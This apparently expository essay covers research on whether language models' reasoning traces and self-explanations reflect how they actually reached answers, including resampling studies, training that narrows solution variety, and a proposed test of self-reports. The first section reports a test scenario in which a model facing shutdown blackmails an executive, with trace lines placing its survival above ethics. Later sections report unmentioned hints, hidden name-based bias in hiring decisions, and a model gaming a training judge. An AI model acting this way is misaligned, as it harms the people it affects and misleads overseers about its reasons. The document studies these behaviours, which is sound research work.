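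When a sentence is removed from a model's reasoning, the model sometimes writes the same idea again a few lines later, which hides the effect of removing it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. They tested this on a fictional scenario in which an AI system is about to be shut down and can blackmail the executive responsible. Some traces contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These ideas disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect.

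If a model explained its choice by quoting its sentence about survival, it would be quoting the trace correctly, but that sentence apparently had little to do with the choice. The researchers acknowledge that self-preservation could still have been a motive, since it could influence the network's choice without appearing in the trace.

They also found that sentences written by hand, or copied from other traces, had little effect on the decision. Replacement sentences that the model generated itself had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. Experiments that edit traces by hand may therefore underestimate how much written reasoning matters.

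Resampling also shows how an unmentioned hint affects a trace. Macar and colleagues took traces in which a model had followed a hint, a professor's wrong answer, without mentioning it. They removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, and let it finish each time. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually as the model was given more of the trace, with no single sentence deciding the outcome. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen the hint. The hint slightly biased many choices about what to recall and when to reconsider, so "I followed the professor" would disclose the cause but not how it worked.

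Some influences become visible only when researchers compare many runs. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3 8B decide whether to interview job applicants, and generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name. Models in such tests almost never mention an applicant's ethnicity or gender, and each trace might look like a reasonable assessment of the applicant. Yet the kinds of sentence in the traces differed between names typical of Black women and names typical of white men, and these differences statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the names' effect on the decisions. The pattern was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

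### How training narrows the choice of paths

Companies train many reasoning models partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems, and a program rewards it for correct answers, whichever method it used. If the model factors quadratics slightly more often than it tries numbers, the program rewards factoring more often, which makes the model factor even more. Once a method becomes so rare that the model stops using it, training can no longer reinforce it.

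d'Aliberti and colleagues tested for this with five kinds of problem that have several correct solutions. They compared a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, before and after training with three versions of the method. Its correct solutions became less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the model could solve 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 afterwards.

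One study measured variety as the chance that two correct runs at the same problem give different solutions. This is 1 minus the sum of q² over all solutions, where q is the share of correct runs that give a particular solution. Seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, averaged only 0.232 on the first three of five difficulty levels, although they answered 99.1% of the questions correctly. Running a model more times added few new solutions. On programming problems with several hundred solutions on average, 512 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol found between one and four.

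For most of these problems, a different solution means a different final answer, such as another way of colouring a diagram. Different routes to the same answer count as different solutions only in the arithmetic puzzles and algebra problems, so the overall figures are indirect evidence about routes.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked at where in a run the variety disappears. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every solution and sort them by their first number and operation.

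The researchers sampled 320 attempts per problem at different stages of training. Between steps 50 and 275, the chance that a single attempt succeeded rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of all solutions that appeared at least once in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The untrained model rarely wrote a valid answer and found only 9.7% of all solutions, so training first widened the range of solutions the model found and then narrowed it.

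The later model could still use many of the paths it no longer chose. Twenty-eight openings appeared at step 50 but not once in 320 attempts at step 275. When the researchers supplied the first number and operation, the later model completed a solution with that opening 52.9% of the time. A path can therefore be missing from hundreds of runs even though the model can follow it, and a user's hint about where to start might bring it back.

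The same narrowing appears in a math word problem. Henry wants to bake twice as many cookies as last year, accidentally bakes 15 too many, drops 5 and has 110 left. How many did he bake last year? An untrained 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct runs: 110 + 5 = 115, 115 − 15 = 100, and half of 100 is 50. A version trained directly with rewards never worked backwards in 64 runs, and it used the equation 2x + 15 − 5 = 110 in 53 of them.

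OLMo-3, which went through two other kinds of training before it was trained with rewards, still worked backwards in 6 of 64 runs. On six sets of mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 44.7% to 61.3% over the three stages, while the variety of its first calculations barely changed. The order of training may explain this, but OLMo-3 and Qwen also differ in other ways.

Attempts to preserve variety have had mixed results. D'Aliberti and colleagues made small models more accurate and more varied by keeping one example of every correct solution the model found and training on all of them equally. Lee and colleagues tested methods that reward a model for writing solutions that look different. Their small model's 16 correct solutions to a problem contained an average of 2.30 approaches before training, and between 1.52 and 1.88 after training with these methods. They then rewarded solutions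 that a second language model classified as different in approach. The average fell to about 1.4 or 1.5 by an independent judge's count, so the model had apparently learned to score well with the judge used in training.

### The typical path and the actual one

Repeated runs show what a model tends to do. They can also show that a step is optional. For example, if one successful run converts 66666 to decimal and another just drops a leading zero, neither step is necessary. But repeated runs can't show which method a past run used.

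Suppose a model solved x² − 5x = 6 last week and nobody kept the trace. A user now asks the model to solve the equation again in a new run and explain how. Even if the explanation describes the new run perfectly, last week's run may have used a different method. If successful runs factor 70% of the time and try numbers 30% of the time, two independent successful runs use the same method with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%.

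This probability is one minus d'Aliberti and colleagues' measure of variety. The less a model's runs vary, the more often a fresh run's account will be true of a past run. On one set of colouring problems, 95.1% of pairs of correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol were identical, so a fresh run could nearly always name the colouring that an earlier run had found. Training that narrows a model's choices can thus make its accounts more accurate without giving it any access to its past runs, so these accounts are true by luck, like "I factored it".

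The runs that people most want explained are often unusual. A fresh run at Naskręcki's problem would probably describe the opening correctly, since all eleven runs shared it, but it would probably not reach the symmetry argument that simplified the final calculation, which nine of the eleven missed. Published results may also be unusual, because people often select the best of several attempts. On a problem with many valid solutions, such as Knuth's, a fresh run might find a different one.

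Showing the finished solution to a fresh run makes its account of how the problem was solved more convincing, but not necessarily more accurate. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) reports that models can write seemingly coherent reasoning when the prompt includes the answer, even though they are poor at deducing the answer from the reasoning alone. Given Naskręcki's official solution, a fresh run could describe all seven steps in order, and the description would read just as well even if the successful run had found step 6 first.

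A fresh run is also a poor guide to the original one if anything about the setup has changed. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that different models tend to settle on different solutions, so a newer version of a model may tend to produce different solutions too. The prompt also matters. If a user had suggested working backwards on the cookie problem, fresh runs without that suggestion would indicate the wrong method.

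Resampling from a saved trace avoids much of this uncertainty because it starts from the actual run. But it requires at least part of the trace. Anyone who has that part can already read what the model wrote, and resampling helps them find out which of those steps made a difference.

### Testing accounts against recorded paths

Researchers could measure how much of a model's accuracy comes from describing the typical path. They would need problems with several paths that people can reliably tell apart, and an open model so that they could keep every trace. They could run the model 100 times on each problem and have people sort the successful traces by path without seeing the model's accounts.

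Researchers would then ask the model how it had solved the problem. They would ask with its own trace in context, with no trace, and with the trace of another run that had reached the same answer by a different path. The visible answer should contain only the result, such as "6 and −1", because an added explanation could reveal the path. If the model describes the other run's path as readily as its own, it is only reading the trace in its context.

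The important comparison is between how often an account matches its own run and how often it matches other successful runs at the same problem. In the quadratic example, if a model's account is always "I factored it," it matches its own run 70% of the time and other runs 70% of the time. The difference is zero, so the accounts contain no information about individual runs. If the account always correctly describes the method used, it matches its own run every time and other runs 58% of the time, a difference of 42 percentage points.

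Accuracy alone would make the first model look fairly good, so researchers should also report results separately for each path.

The largest possible difference equals the measure of variety, so the test works badly on a model that nearly always takes the same path. If 95.1% of pairs match, even perfect accounts would score less than 5 points above the comparison. Researchers could avoid this problem by starting some runs with a rare opening, as Zhou and Li did, and deleting that opening along with the trace before asking for an account.

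The test would cover only the written path, since a trace may not match the network's internal computation. With no trace in context, a model should do no better on its own runs than on other runs. If it did, some clue about the path must have survived, perhaps in the wording or format of the answer. Researchers could check by asking a different model to guess the path from the same text. If it guessed just as well, any reader could use the clue, so the first model's success would not be evidence of privileged access.
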